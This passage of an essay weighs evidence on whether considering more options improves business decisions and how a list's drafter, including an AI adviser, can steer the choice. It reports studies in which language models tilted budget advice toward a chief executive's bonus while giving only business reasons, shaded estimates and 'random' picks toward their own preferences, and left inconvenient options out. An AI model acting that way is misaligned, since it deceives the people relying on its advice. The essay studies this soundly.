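Lindblom also observed that "a policy is not always a decision". A government can run a deficit that nobody chose, because the deficit results from many separate choices about taxes and spending. Langley and colleagues make a similar argument about companies. They quote a General Motors executive who often did not know when the company had made a decision. He couldn't remember a committee taking a vote. Usually somebody summed up the developing position, and the others nodded or stated their terms for agreeing.

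They also repeat a story about another large car company, whose top managers supposedly hired consultants to find out who had decided to introduce a major new model. Somebody may have decided, but Langley and colleagues guess that the car could instead have come from thousands of small choices about things like bumpers and assembly lines, after one person made a clay model and another worked out what it would mean for the engineering. The story is hearsay, but if their guess is right, there was no list of options to count.

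When there is a decision, researchers may look for it in the wrong place. If a company announces a new factory, they may find the board minute that approved it, which lists one option. But the owner may have decided six months earlier when she visited the site, possibly after rejecting other sites that no document mentions. The chemical company du Pont considered and rejected an organization based on separate divisions three times before adopting one in 1921. A researcher who studied only the final approval might record a single option, although the company had been weighing it against its existing structure for some time.

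Langley and colleagues add that researchers prefer to study decisions that leave a paper trail, such as computer purchases, and organizations bureaucratic enough to produce one. This could bias a count of options in either direction. Formal purchasing rules often require several bids, which lengthens the list, while a count taken at formal approval would miss the options already dropped, which are usually most of them.

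These are good reasons to distrust the exact figures, but they are a weaker defence of short lists, because the number of options at the final approval matters even if there were more earlier. A board that sees one proposal can't compare it with the sites the owner rejected, so it depends on the judgment of whoever screened them out, perhaps without knowing it. And if a new car emerged without anybody choosing it, probably nobody compared it with another use of the money either. An advocate of longer lists would tell the General Motors committee to ask, before agreeing, what else the company could do.

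## Whether more options cause better decisions

People who advise executives to find a second option assume that it improves the result. Nutt, the Kiel researchers and Eisenhardt all found that decisions with more options went better or faster, but none of them set the number of options considered. The managers chose it themselves, and their reasons may also have affected how the decisions turned out.

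### Easier decisions

Managers may look for more options when a decision is easy, because they have time and nobody is fighting over the outcome. Easy decisions also succeed more often. Suppose managers look for several options in 30 of 100 easy decisions but in only 10 of 100 hard ones, and that easy decisions succeed 80 percent of the time and hard ones 40 percent, however many options managers consider.

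| | Several options | One option |
|---|---|---|
| Easy decisions that succeed | 24 of 30 | 56 of 70 |
| Hard decisions that succeed | 4 of 10 | 36 of 90 |
| All decisions that succeed | 28 of 40 (70%) | 92 of 160 (57.5%) |

This is almost the gap Nutt reported in 1999 (70 percent versus 56 percent), even though the extra options in the example contribute nothing. His study is the most exposed to this problem because it counted a decision as successful if the organization used it. A political fight can both cut short the search for options and stop people from adopting the result.

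There is some evidence that easy decisions turn out better. In *Successful everyday decision making*, Banks and Gamblin (2022) ran three experiments in which people described a decision they were facing, such as what to have for dinner or whether to apply for a job. Across 690 decisions, people gave the highest success ratings to those they made often, found simple and knew a lot about. People who tended to think analytically did no better. Every participant chose between exactly two options, so the experiments can't show whether a third option would have helped.

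It is less clear that managers search more when a decision is easy. *An Empirical Examination of the Strategic Decision-Making Process* (Shepherd, 2014), a doctoral thesis based on 30 interviews and 357 questionnaires, found that managers gathered and analysed less information when a decision was uncertain. Shepherd separately measured comprehensiveness, or how exhaustively a team gathers information and generates and weighs options, which is probably closer to the number of options. A decision's familiarity, urgency, uncertainty and importance together explained less than 1 percent of the differences in comprehensiveness beyond what the team, the firm and its environment explained.

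Difficulty can also bias the comparison the other way, if people search harder when they are in trouble. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), a study of professional chess, found that players made worse moves when they took longer over them, probably because they think longest when they can't see a good move. The low ratings of the Kiel team's four-option decisions may have a similar explanation.

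### Better managers

Good managers may look for more options and also be better at choosing among them and carrying out the choice, so their better results may not come from having more options. This problem is most serious in Eisenhardt's comparison of eight firms, because her fast teams differed from the slow ones in several other ways. It is least serious in the Kiel study, because one team made all 83 decisions.

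Shepherd's thesis allows a rough estimate of how much difference this makes. Top teams with more expertise were more comprehensive, with a standardized coefficient of 0.24 (a team one standard deviation more expert was 0.24 standard deviations more comprehensive). Expertise also had a correlation of 0.26 with the quality of the decision. If expertise were the only link between the two, comprehensiveness and quality would still have a correlation of about

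0.24 × 0.26 ≈ 0.06

Given that a fifth of the decisions had several options, Nutt's gap in success rates corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11. So if option counts follow the same pattern as comprehensiveness, managers' skill alone could account for about half of the gap. This estimate is crude. The same person rated the team and the decision, which probably inflates the 0.26, but a questionnaire also measures expertise imperfectly and misses other qualities that help managers both consider more options and make better decisions.

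Two later papers suggest what those qualities might be. In *Psychological Antecedents of Decision Comprehensiveness and Their Relationship to Decision Quality*, Carr, Vardaman and colleagues (2021) studied leaders of family firms and found that a leader's appetite for risk and enjoyment of thinking influenced comprehensiveness and, through it, decision quality and firm performance. But a leader who enjoys thinking may also judge a single proposal better, in which case the study would attribute to comprehensiveness an effect that comes from the leader.

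In *Fast and high-quality decision-making*, Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues (2023) similarly argue, from 117 strategic decisions and six interviews with top managers, that teams make faster and better decisions when their members share information and decide jointly. They think such teams produce many ideas in a short time. If so, a longer list of options may be partly a result of a team working well, and giving a longer list to a team that works badly might not help much. The article may well use the same data as Shepherd's thesis, in which a second manager had also answered questions about exactly 117 of the decisions. In that case, the evidence is older than the publication date suggests.

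### Memory and self-assessment

People who know that a decision worked may remember having thought it through more carefully than they did. This bias is most likely in surveys that ask a manager to describe a past decision and its result on the same form. Nutt's results for sustained use are less vulnerable to it because he collected accounts of each decision before anyone knew whether it would last two years, though his informants already knew how the first months had gone. The Kiel counts avoid this problem only if the researchers recorded the options when the decisions were being made.

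Self-ratings like those in Kiel also have the weakness that even a careful questionnaire can build in a link between thinking and success. Banks and Gamblin measured people's satisfaction with a decision by asking whether they agreed with several statements, including that it would be successful, that they had thought carefully about it, and that they were fully informed. People who had deliberated for longer could therefore score higher even if their decisions turned out no better.

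### What comprehensiveness scales measure

Researchers have studied comprehensiveness much more than the number of options, and reviewers sometimes treat that research as evidence about both. But the questionnaires used to measure comprehensiveness cover much more than options. The management researcher James Fredrickson, who developed an early measure in 1984, asked about four stages of a decision, including generating alternatives. For each stage he scored things like who took part, how much money the firm spent and whether it looked outside for information.

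Vassilis Papadakis studied 70 decisions in 38 Greek manufacturing firms. His scoring used five stages and eight features, including scheduled meetings, consultants and the number of years of past data that managers reviewed. The number of options was not one of the eight features. A firm could get a high score by holding many meetings about one proposal, hiring consultants to study it and reviewing ten years of figures.

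Other scales come closer. A 2004 scale for teams developing new products asks about developing and searching for alternative courses of action, but also about criteria and explanations. Ismail and Zhao (2017), in *Comprehensiveness in Strategic Decision Making*, list items from other questionnaires, including the breadth of reports prepared, the use of linear programming (a mathematical method for allocating resources) and how quickly managers choose. They argue that the measure should exclude speed and should separate formal analysis from informal ways of considering several options at once. Firms sometimes carry out formal analysis as a ritual, and Ismail and Zhao doubt that it helps when a market is changing fast.

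With such different measures, it isn't surprising that the results conflict. These are some of the findings that Shepherd's thesis summarizes.

| Year | Sample | Result for more comprehensive firms or teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 27 firms in an unstable industry | Worse performance |
| 1984 | 38 firms in a stable industry | Better performance |
| 2008 | 85 US organizations | Better in turbulent conditions; in calm ones, better up to a point and then worse |
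| 2011 | 208 Chinese technology firms | Better new products, but only at high levels of comprehensiveness |
| 2012 | 174 organizations in the Arab Middle East | Better performance |

The 1984 studies suggest that managers should deliberate less when conditions are changing, and the 2008 study suggests the opposite.

### Decision quality and firm performance

*Reconsidering the Strategic Implications of Decision Comprehensiveness* (Forbes, 2007) attributes the confusion partly to researchers who mostly theorized about whether comprehensiveness improves decisions but then measured firm performance. Of the nine studies published since 1990 that Forbes reviewed, most tested performance.

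He gives several reasons why the two are different. Regulation or the structure of an industry may leave managers little freedom, so that good decisions barely affect profits. Thorough analysis may help a firm in ways unrelated to the decision, for example by making it look respectable to the people who finance it. And firms that are doing well may be able to afford more analysis, so success may come first. Most of the studies measured everything at about the same time, so they can't rule this out. Papadakis found that his Greek firms were more comprehensive when their profits were higher. But in Shepherd's thesis, past performance and spare resources made almost no difference to comprehensiveness once he allowed for other influences, so the evidence that success leads to more analysis is mixed.

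Measuring firm performance instead of decision quality also makes a real effect much harder to detect. Suppose comprehensiveness has a correlation of 0.3 with decision quality, and decision quality has a correlation of 0.3 with performance. If comprehensiveness and performance have no other connection, the correlation between them is only 0.09. A researcher would need nearly a thousand firms for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The largest sample of firms in Shepherd's table of comprehensiveness studies is 373.

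The distinction between decision quality and performance also applies to the three field studies of options. Eisenhardt looked at the firms' later performance. The Kiel managers rated how individual decisions had turned out, which is closer to quality but includes luck. Nutt measured whether organizations used the decision, which is neither quality nor performance.

Forbes' other explanation is that researchers lump together two kinds of difficult environment. In one, managers lack information but could get it, so analysis should help. In the other, the information doesn't exist or supports several interpretations equally well. Film companies, for example, have plenty of data on past releases but can't tell from it why one film succeeded and another failed. Forbes proposes that comprehensiveness improves decisions only when information is both plentiful and clear. The paper doesn't test this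 proposal, which concerns analysis more than options. A film company that can't predict which script will succeed may still benefit from having three to choose from, or from having another to fall back on if the first loses its director.

### The dispute over 37 studies

*Method in the madness* (Samba, Tabesh and colleagues, 2021), the largest attempt to combine the evidence, is a meta-analysis of 37 studies. It pooled their results and tested whether differences in their methods explained differences in their findings. Comprehensiveness was positively linked to firm outcomes, but Samba and colleagues concluded that the link was probably an artefact of subjective measures, in which managers rate how well their firm is doing. They also concluded that it mattered little whether researchers left time between measuring how a firm decided and measuring how it performed.

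Subjective measures can easily create a link between thoroughness and results. Cheerful managers may rate both their firm's thoroughness and its results generously, which makes the two ratings rise together. If cheerfulness accounts for a fifth of the variation in each rating, the ratings will have a correlation of 0.2 even when thoroughness has no effect on results.

Miller and McKee (2021) replied in the same journal with *Decision comprehensiveness and the outcomes of firms*. They call the meta-analysis generally well conducted but say its authors misinterpreted their data and analyses on both points. They re-examined the study and present new findings that they think count against the idea that subjective measures produce the link. They also question the conclusion that timing is unimportant.

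Miller and McKee's position on timing is more plausible. A strategic decision can take years to affect a firm's results, so a study that measures thoroughness and results in the same month mostly compares current thoroughness with the results of old decisions. Timing seems not to matter across 37 studies, possibly because few of them waited long enough to measure results.

The question about subjective measures is harder to settle, even with good data. A link that appeared only where managers rated their own firms would fit Samba and colleagues' explanation. But it would also fit Forbes' argument, because objective figures such as return on assets cover the whole firm, and the effect of a few better decisions may be too small to detect in them. Managers' ratings may be biased, but they can reflect things that profit figures leave out. The best comparison would use ratings from people who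 had no part in the decision, as Nutt tried to do.

Neither side was new to the question. Papadakis co-wrote the meta-analysis, and Chet Miller carried out the 2008 study of 85 US organizations. That doesn't make either side wrong, but neither is a neutral judge of the other. Whichever side is right, the answer would apply mainly to thoroughness in general, because a firm with a high thoroughness score may have considered five options or studied one extremely well.

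### Experiments

Experiments randomly assign some people to search more, so easier decisions and better managers are spread evenly between the groups. Siebert and Keeney's experiments showed that prompts can lead people to list more and better options, but did not test what happened after people chose. The trials that come closest to measuring business outcomes were done with startups.

*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* reports a randomized trial with 116 Italian startups. All received ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether their idea was feasible. The researchers taught about half of the founders to work like scientists, predicting how their idea would perform and rigorously testing those predictions, while the others followed their intuition. Over about a year, the scientifically trained founders performed better and were more likely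 to switch to a different idea, but no more likely to drop out.

Another trial of this kind of training had less encouraging results, according to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab. Trained founders were about 20 percentage points more likely to give up, and slightly less likely to change direction more than twice. Their revenue was slightly higher for the first year and a half, but not significantly different by the end. The Italian trial followed founders for only about a year, so the advantage it found might also have faded later. Giving up on a bad idea early is still valuable, even if it doesn't raise the revenue of the firms that remain.

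In both trials the researchers changed how founders tested ideas and let them decide how many to consider. A founder who switches ideas has considered a second option, but only after the first disappointed. The results are therefore at least as much evidence for the fire officers' habit of checking events against expectations as for longer lists of options.

*The Effect of Choosing Teams and Ideas on Entrepreneurial Performance* comes closer to varying the options themselves. The researchers randomly assigned more than 900 people in over 300 teams to choose their idea, their members, both or neither. Teams that chose only their idea did best. This does not show that having options helps, because teams that chose both also had options and did worse. People may also work harder on an idea they picked, and the experiment did not set how many ideas a team compared before picking one.

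In their first experiment, Banks and Gamblin randomly assigned some participants to list up to six features that mattered and rate both options on each one. Of these, 53 percent intended to choose the option they had written down first, compared with 67 percent of a control group that only thought about the decision. The difference is of borderline statistical significance, but it suggests that a few minutes of structured comparison can make people less attached to their first idea. Across the three experiments, however, a full analysis of features predicted satisfaction no better than simpler rules did, so it isn't clear that people gained anything by changing their minds.

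### A trial that would settle it

A convincing study would randomly select half of the proposals about to go to decision-makers. For each one selected, someone other than the original proposer would have to develop a serious second option with its own cost estimate. The researchers would record every option before the decision, so the list wouldn't depend on memory. Years later, judges who didn't know which proposals had been selected would assess the results, including what happened when the company rejected a proposal.

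The main obstacle is the number of decisions needed. If the true effect were as large as Nutt's gap, the study would need about 370 decisions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If half of the gap came from better managers or easier decisions, the study would need about 1,500. The Kiel company made 83 top-management decisions in 18 months, and at that rate it would take nearly seven years to make 370 decisions and more than 27 to make 1,500. Most companies make far fewer strategic decisions, so many companies would have to take part and agree on what counted as a second option.

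Executives also have good reasons to refuse a randomized experiment. Few would let chance decide how they examine a $500 million purchase, and a seller may not wait while the buyer develops an alternative. Researchers would have to wait years for results, a long time for a doctoral student or a consultant. Questionnaires are much easier to send out, which helps explain why the field has so many of them.

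A smaller trial looks feasible. Companies that require business units to submit a second choice with each investment proposal could have introduced the rule in a random half of their units first. Equipment purchases and shop sites would suit such a trial, because large companies make many similar decisions about them and can check the costs and sales later. The results would apply less well to acquisitions, but within a year the company could learn how often head office picked the second choice and whether it rejected more proposals when it had an alternative to compare them with.

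## The case that a short list gives power to its writer

Even if extra options did nothing for the average decision, the length of the list could still affect who really makes it. The idea of agenda control comes from political science. The American scholar Elmer Eric Schattschneider wrote that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power", an often-cited line from his book *The Semi-Sovereign People*, according to Pedro Doria's wiki page *Schattschneider*. In the early 1960s, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Decisions and Nondecisions* that powerful people can limit decision making to "safe" issues, so that awkward ones never come up. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, turned agenda control into a mathematical model in which a body such as a school board proposes a budget, and voters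 can only accept it or fall back on the status quo. The board wants to spend as much as it can, and it gets more than most voters would like because nobody else can propose a budget.

### Ten options and one consultant

Suppose a retailer is running out of warehouse space and has ten feasible ways to deal with it. The executive in charge would rank them from option 1, her favourite, down to option 10, and she prefers all ten to doing nothing. But she hasn't worked them out herself, so a consultant writes the list and she picks the option she likes best from it.

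If the consultant is unbiased and shows her *k* of the ten options at random, the list includes option 1 with probability *k*/10. The best option on the list has an average rank of 11/(*k* + 1), so a longer list helps her a lot at first.

Now suppose the consultant earns a commission on option 7, a warehouse run by AI software. If he lists only option 7, she takes it because it is better than running out of space. If her company requires three options, he adds two weak ones, as the staff did in the joke about Henry Kissinger. Option 8 might be a site two hours away, and option 9 a contract with a competitor's delivery business. She compares the three and still chooses option 7, probably with more confidence than if it had been the only one listed.

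| Options on the list | Unbiased consultant: chance that option 1 is listed | Unbiased consultant: average rank of the best option listed | Consultant who wants option 7: what she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.5 | Option 7 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.7 | Option 7 |
| 3 | 30% | 2.8 | Option 7 |
| 4 | 40% | 2.2 | Option 7 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.8 | Option 6 |

If the list must have five options, the consultant can no longer steer the executive to option 7, because only three options are worse and he has to include a better one. This limit is partly due to the example's fixed set of options. A real consultant can invent more bad options or split one into variants, so asking him for a longer list protects the executive very little.

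The trick requires the consultant to know the executive's preferences. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer knows what voters want, but a consultant often has to guess. If he adds two of the other nine options at random, there is only an 8.3 percent chance that she will consider both worse than option 7, and otherwise he loses his commission. With a list of one, he needs to know only that she prefers option 7 to doing nothing. A short list is therefore most useful to a drafter who doesn't know the executive well, and a rule requiring three options constrains such a drafter. The rule is much less of a constraint on an assistant who has worked for her for ten years, or perhaps on an AI system with access to her emails and past decisions.

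### Options from somebody else

An independent option comes to the executive from a source the drafter doesn't control. Suppose a colleague with no stake in the outcome suggests *m* options, drawn at random from the nine other than option 7. The executive still picks option 7 only if every suggestion is option 8, 9 or 10. The probability of that is 3/9 for one suggestion, 3/9 × 2/8 for two, and 3/9 × 2/8 × 1/7 for three.

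| Independent options | Chance that option 7 survives | Average rank of what she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 7.0 |
| 1 | 33% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 2.5 |

These figures are the same whether the consultant listed one option or four, because everything he added was worse than option 7. So the executive does better with two options from two people than with four from the consultant. Most research on options counts the options, but in this example the number of sources matters far more.

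An independent option also helps most when the drafter's favourite is bad. If the consultant had wanted option 2, one independent suggestion would have failed to displace it 89 percent of the time, but she would have lost little by taking it. One suggestion would always displace option 10. The colleague who makes the suggestion doesn't have to be impartial. A head of property who wants a new warehouse for his own reasons still improves her choice if the warehouse is option 4. At the car company in Martin's study, the head of personnel found a cheaper training course because he was in a dispute with the finance department.

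The colleague's suggestions help less if they aren't really independent. Perhaps he has read the consultant's paper and can't think past it, or has asked the consultant's firm for advice. Suppose that with probability *r* he merely repeats the consultant's list, and otherwise suggests options at random as before. If *p* is the chance that option 7 survives a truly independent suggestion, its chance is now

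*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*

| Options from the colleague | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 47% | 67% | 93% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 27% | 54% | 91% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 21% | 51% | 90% |

With *r* at 0.5, option 7 has a 54 percent chance of surviving two suggestions from one colleague, compared with 8.3 percent when they are independent. More suggestions from the same colleague hardly help, because they can never bring the chance below *r*, but asking more people can. If two colleagues each suggest one option, and each separately has an even chance of repeating the consultant, option 7 survives 44 percent of the time. With three such colleagues, it survives 28 percent of the time. But if the two colleagues repeat the consultant for the same reason, such as having read the same report, they count as one source and the chance goes back to 54 percent.

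### From voters to AI advisers

In 2026 several writers applied similar ideas to AI. The closest match is *Towards Selection as Power*, by de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) of the bank Santander's AI lab. They define selection power as the capacity to influence outcomes by shaping which options exist, which of them people see, and how the accompanying reasons frame them. In one failure they describe, "selection by exclusion", a system leaves out valid options that don't suit its objective, as the consultant does with options 1 to 6. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly argues that AI systems, by structuring people's choices, in effect act as decision-makers even where humans formally have the last word. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks how much power people can lose to an AI system that only gives advice.

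eWeek's *Using AI for Board Tasks ‘Completely Bypasses the Chair’s Strategic Thinking’* reports that researchers writing for *Harvard Business Review* interviewed 27 chairs of companies listed in Toronto. They warned that chairs who use AI to automate tasks such as drawing up the agenda may lose influence over the board. City AM's opinion piece *Can AI replace the boardroom?* focuses more on software vendors. It describes the cost savings proposed by Oracle's AI modules and the supply chain changes recommended by SAP's systems as "decisions presented as options".

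Some people welcome the shift. *The Great Power Shift* (Schrage and Kiron, 2025), an MIT Sloan Management Review report produced with Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), argues that organizations get better results when AI systems generate sets of choices instead of a single best answer. It also predicts that the power to shape decision environments will supersede the power to make individual decisions. The report draws on interviews with senior leaders and examples such as the drug company Sanofi, which uses AI to help managers move money out of disappointing projects. TCS's *Intelligent Choice Architectures Reimagine Decision Making* goes further, claiming that people become more empowered as organizations give more power to the AI systems that design their choices.

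That could be true in the ten-option example if the system is unbiased. Showing the executive four options instead of one then improves the average rank of her choice from 5.5 to 2.2, and she still decides. If the system leans towards option 7, showing her four options changes nothing. The optimists assume that the system is unbiased, or at least that the company has designed it well.

Applying Romer and Rosenthal's model of voters to an executive with a chatbot requires several inferences. The model is about public spending, and none of the works above compares an executive's full ranking of options with the list she received. The evidence that executives often choose from whatever reaches them comes from Nutt's cases, which are older than language models. Researchers have measured leanings in AI systems, but in other tasks, such as estimating quantities or recommending how much to invest.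 The arithmetic follows from its assumptions, but whether they describe a company that drafts with AI is still mostly a guess.

### When the idea is the executive's own

In many decisions the executive gets no list of options, because she already knows what she wants. The most common source of options in Nutt's 1999 cases was an idea the manager already had. In such cases the drafter only writes the justification and has little power over the choice.

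Experimental evidence suggests that AI systems are good at this job, perhaps too good. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked eight language models how much a fictional company should spend on investments such as a research programme. Each model received a document showing that the chief executive would earn a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials the company was on course to reach the target, and in the other half it was $30,000 short, so cutting the investment could secure the bonus. Two sentences in the instructions stated whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. Every model was also instructed to be objective.

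| Model reports to | Extra share of the budget cut when the bonus was at risk |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | 8.1 points |
| Board | 3.5 points |
| External auditor | 4.3 points |

The gap between the chief executive and the auditor is 3.8 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen (p = 0.065). Comparing the chief executive with the board and auditor together gives a clearer result (4.2 points, p = 0.027). When the investment had no effect on operating income, the bonus made no detectable difference. In a follow-up, models that reported to the chief executive cut 12.2 points more when the bonus was the chief executive's and 4.2 points more when it was another executive's.

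Only five of the eight models showed the effect clearly, and the eight included small, older systems such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models recommended an amount of money, so the experiment doesn't show which options they would have listed. But it suggests that an AI drafter may lean towards whatever the executive wants, in which case the executive loses no power to it.

When a chief executive takes a proposal to the board, she is the drafter and the directors choose from a list of one. In one trial that So and Imas reproduce, the model's reasoning included the points that discontinuing the research programme would secure the bonus and that the bonus should not drive the decision. Its recommendation mentioned neither point and gave only business reasons, such as the departure of the lead chemist. Directors who read only that recommendation would have no reason to suspect a conflict of interest.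 So AI may help executives justify their own ideas and also strengthen their agenda control over the board.

An executive who brings her own aim may also depend on the drafter for ways to achieve it. Thomson Reuters, which sells an AI assistant to lawyers, describes a games company's chief executive who bypassed his legal team and asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million bonus. He followed ChatGPT's plan step by step and lost in a Delaware court. He had chosen the aim himself, and his question ruled out the obvious alternative, which was to pay the bonus.

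### When the executive can refuse

No executive has to accept the list. She can reject it, or send the consultant away to find something better.

Refusing a proposal helps less than it seems to, because it leaves the status quo in place. Romer and Rosenthal show that the worse the status quo is, the more the body making the proposal can get. Suppose a typical voter wants the school to spend $100 per household, and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If rejecting the budget leaves spending at $90, she will accept anything up to $110. If it leaves $60, she will accept $140, and if it leaves the school with nothing, she will accept $200. Oddly, the model therefore implies that most voters may be better off when the school board can raise some money without asking them, since the board then has less to threaten them with.

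In Romer and Rosenthal's examples, the law fixes what happens after a rejection. In a company, the drafter often describes what will happen if the executive rejects the proposal. If the consultant tells her that the warehouse will be full by March, she will accept almost anything. If one of her own staff finds that the space would last another two years, she might prefer waiting to option 7 and reject the only option on the list. An independent check of the status quo is therefore nearly as useful as an independent option.

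Asking the same consultant for more options doesn't change much, because he can offer options 8 and 9 and she will still go back to option 7. She does better if she reasons about why she got this list. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) reports that earlier theorists had concluded that whoever sets the agenda has almost dictatorial influence when people vote for what they prefer at each stage, and much less when they vote strategically. It shows that the agenda setter's influence over strategic voters grows again when the full range of agendas that parliaments allow is available. An executive who knows about the commission can guess that the consultant left something out, but she still can't choose an option she hasn't heard of.

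People may also refuse less as they get used to an adviser. Oberman points out that being free to ignore advice is a property of a single exchange, and that reliance can grow over many. In his model, a person follows the advice in a fraction ε of cases, and each round changes that fraction:

ε (next round) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance, and δ is how fast that reliance fades. With η at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, someone who starts by following the advice 10 percent of the time will follow it about 42 percent of the time after five rounds and 56 percent after ten, and the rate levels off at two-thirds. A message can build reliance even when it recommends what the person would have done anyway, so an executive who gets sound help with twenty small decisions may check the advice less carefully when making the warehouse decision.

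Oberman's paper is theoretical and has no data on executives. His model also leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan, as a good executive would with a list of options. The paper explains how the freedom to refuse could weaken, but not how often this happens.

### When the drafter fears discovery

A consultant who hides six better options from an executive risks losing her as a client if she later hears about one of them from a competitor. Consultants need repeat business, so this risk ought to keep many of them fairly honest.

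It works less well for omissions than for lies, because the consultant can say that he didn't think of option 1, and that may be true. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) likewise criticizes the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz for not separating issues that somebody covertly kept off the agenda from issues that were missing because of a general bias in the system. If the executive has only the list, she can't tell whether an option was left out deliberately either.

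An AI system has no fees to lose, although the company that sells it does. The system's leanings can also be hard to see. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' apparent preferences affected answers that should have been neutral. In one test, the researchers asked for the number of spots on all living giraffes and said that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate was below 40 million. In the reasoning summary for one answer, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and moved down in stages to 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest. In another test, the researchers asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. Many of the models more often picked the activity they had rated higher, and they mostly presented the choice as random.

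Betley and colleagues write that the biases were often small, and they didn't test high-stakes decisions. They found the biases by asking the same question many times with one detail changed. An executive can't make that comparison by reading a single list closely.

An executive can find some omitted options by asking again, which is much easier with software than with a consultant. Lists from language models vary between requests. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) notes that both the brands a model suggests to a shopper and their order can change when somebody repeats the question. If a system includes option 1 in a fifth of its lists, the chance that ten requests all miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Repeating the question can therefore reveal accidental omissions. But if the omission is systematic and the system always leaves out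 option 1, a hundred requests won't turn it up.

The form of the request can matter too. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short user prompt of about thirty tokens (word fragments), asking for a table, defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table can only compare the options in it, though, so the executive should also ask what the drafter left out. Under the scoring guide for AI customer-service agents in *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), an agent that mentions only one option without indicating whether others exist has failed to tell the user about the available options. A consultant who had to disclose that they had considered and dropped nine other options would be taking a bigger risk than one who sent a single proposal with no comment.

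### When staff already had the power

Consultants, vendors and department heads wrote short lists long before chatbots existed, and Nutt's cases include many examples. If an AI system only takes over the consultant's job, it has the same power the consultant had. The executive is then no worse off, and may be better off because the system earns no commission.

This is the most persuasive objection, and for a single drafter it is mostly right. The ten options suggest that the result depends on what happens to the other sources. AI can add a source. Board Agenda's *How forward thinking boards are using AI* (2025) describes a Swiss company whose chair runs his board papers through ChatGPT before meetings to get questions and options for discussion. If ChatGPT's options were truly independent, a single one would cut management's chance of getting option 7 approved to a third. But ChatGPT starts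 from management's papers, so its suggestions may stay close to what management proposed, which would raise *r*.

AI can also take away a source of options. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a chief executive who can't assess a deal alone may ask the board for help. Asking makes her look less able and raises the risk that the board replaces her. A private AI adviser carries no such risk, so she asks the board less often and the directors learn less. The firm's best response in the model is a friendlier board that monitors her less, and giving the directors their own AI only partly offsets this. The model is about solving problems rather than listing options, but a chief executive who consults her directors less often also hears fewer of their options.

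The same could happen further down the company. Suppose the executive used to hear one independent option from each of two colleagues, which left option 7 with an 8.3 percent chance. Now the consultant writes his list with an AI system, and each colleague has an even chance of asking the same system and getting the same list. Option 7's chance rises to 44 percent. The executive still hears from three people, but she has fewer independent sources than she thinks, even though nobody has gained a new kind of power.

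An unintended bias in the system would have the same effect. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models repeatedly ranked AI-related choices first when asked to recommend options in several fields. A system with that bias might well favour a warehouse run by AI software, even though nobody pays it a commission. A consultant's bias affects his own clients, but a widely used system could put option 7 first for many retailers at once. Applying the finding to retailers is an inference, since the study didn't ask about warehouses or observe any companies.

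Much of this depends on the order of work. If the two colleagues write down their options before anyone opens the AI system's list, they can't copy it, and option 7 goes back to an 8.3 percent chance. The executive can then ask the system for its list as a fourth source.

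## Whether AI drafting lengthens or narrows the list

An executive can get twenty options from an AI system in under a minute, so her list can easily grow. But if her colleagues ask the same system, they may all bring her the same options. Writers on AI and strategy tend to stress one effect or the other, and experiments support both.

The optimistic view is that AI lets executives consider more options. *AI is revolutionising strategic decision-making* (2026), a summary of a *Harvard Business Review* article published by the department store association IADS, argues that strategy tools stayed simple for decades because a team could hold and debate only so many alternatives in one planning cycle. AI relaxes that limit. An executive who used to see one proposal can now see twenty, and can put the same question to three vendors' systems. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch,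 Meincke and colleagues, 2026) adds that a poor idea has no negative value because a manager can discard it. If so, the only drawback of more ideas is the time it takes to read them.

On the pessimistic view, the twenty options may be one option worded twenty ways. A second vendor's system will repeat the first because it was trained on much the same text. Each system also tends to produce options that match what the user seems to want, and it will omit the same options each time. A long list of this kind could be worse than a short one because it looks like a thorough search, whereas an executive with one proposal knows that she has only one.

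### Counting distinct options

To choose between these views, we need to know how many of the twenty options are really different. Many researchers measure this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. They compare the embeddings of two texts to get a similarity score, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) treated an idea as a duplicate if it scored above 0.8 against any earlier idea. By that rule, only 200 of 4,000 generated research ideas on a topic were different.

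Other researchers sort answers by meaning. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a program takes each answer in turn and adds it to an existing class if the answer and the class imply each other. Otherwise, it starts a new class. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, coded fitness products by industry context, psychological need and product form, and counted two ideas with the same three labels as one. A portable dumbbell set for travellers, for example, was labelled strength, convenience and traditional equipment. Language models did the labelling, and the researchers corrected the categories. Experienced managers could also code a list by hand, ideally with two of them working separately, as Nutt and his colleague did with case summaries.

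Suppose the retailer that is running out of warehouse space asks a system for twenty options and gets these.

| Kind of option | What the system listed | Number |
|---|---|---|
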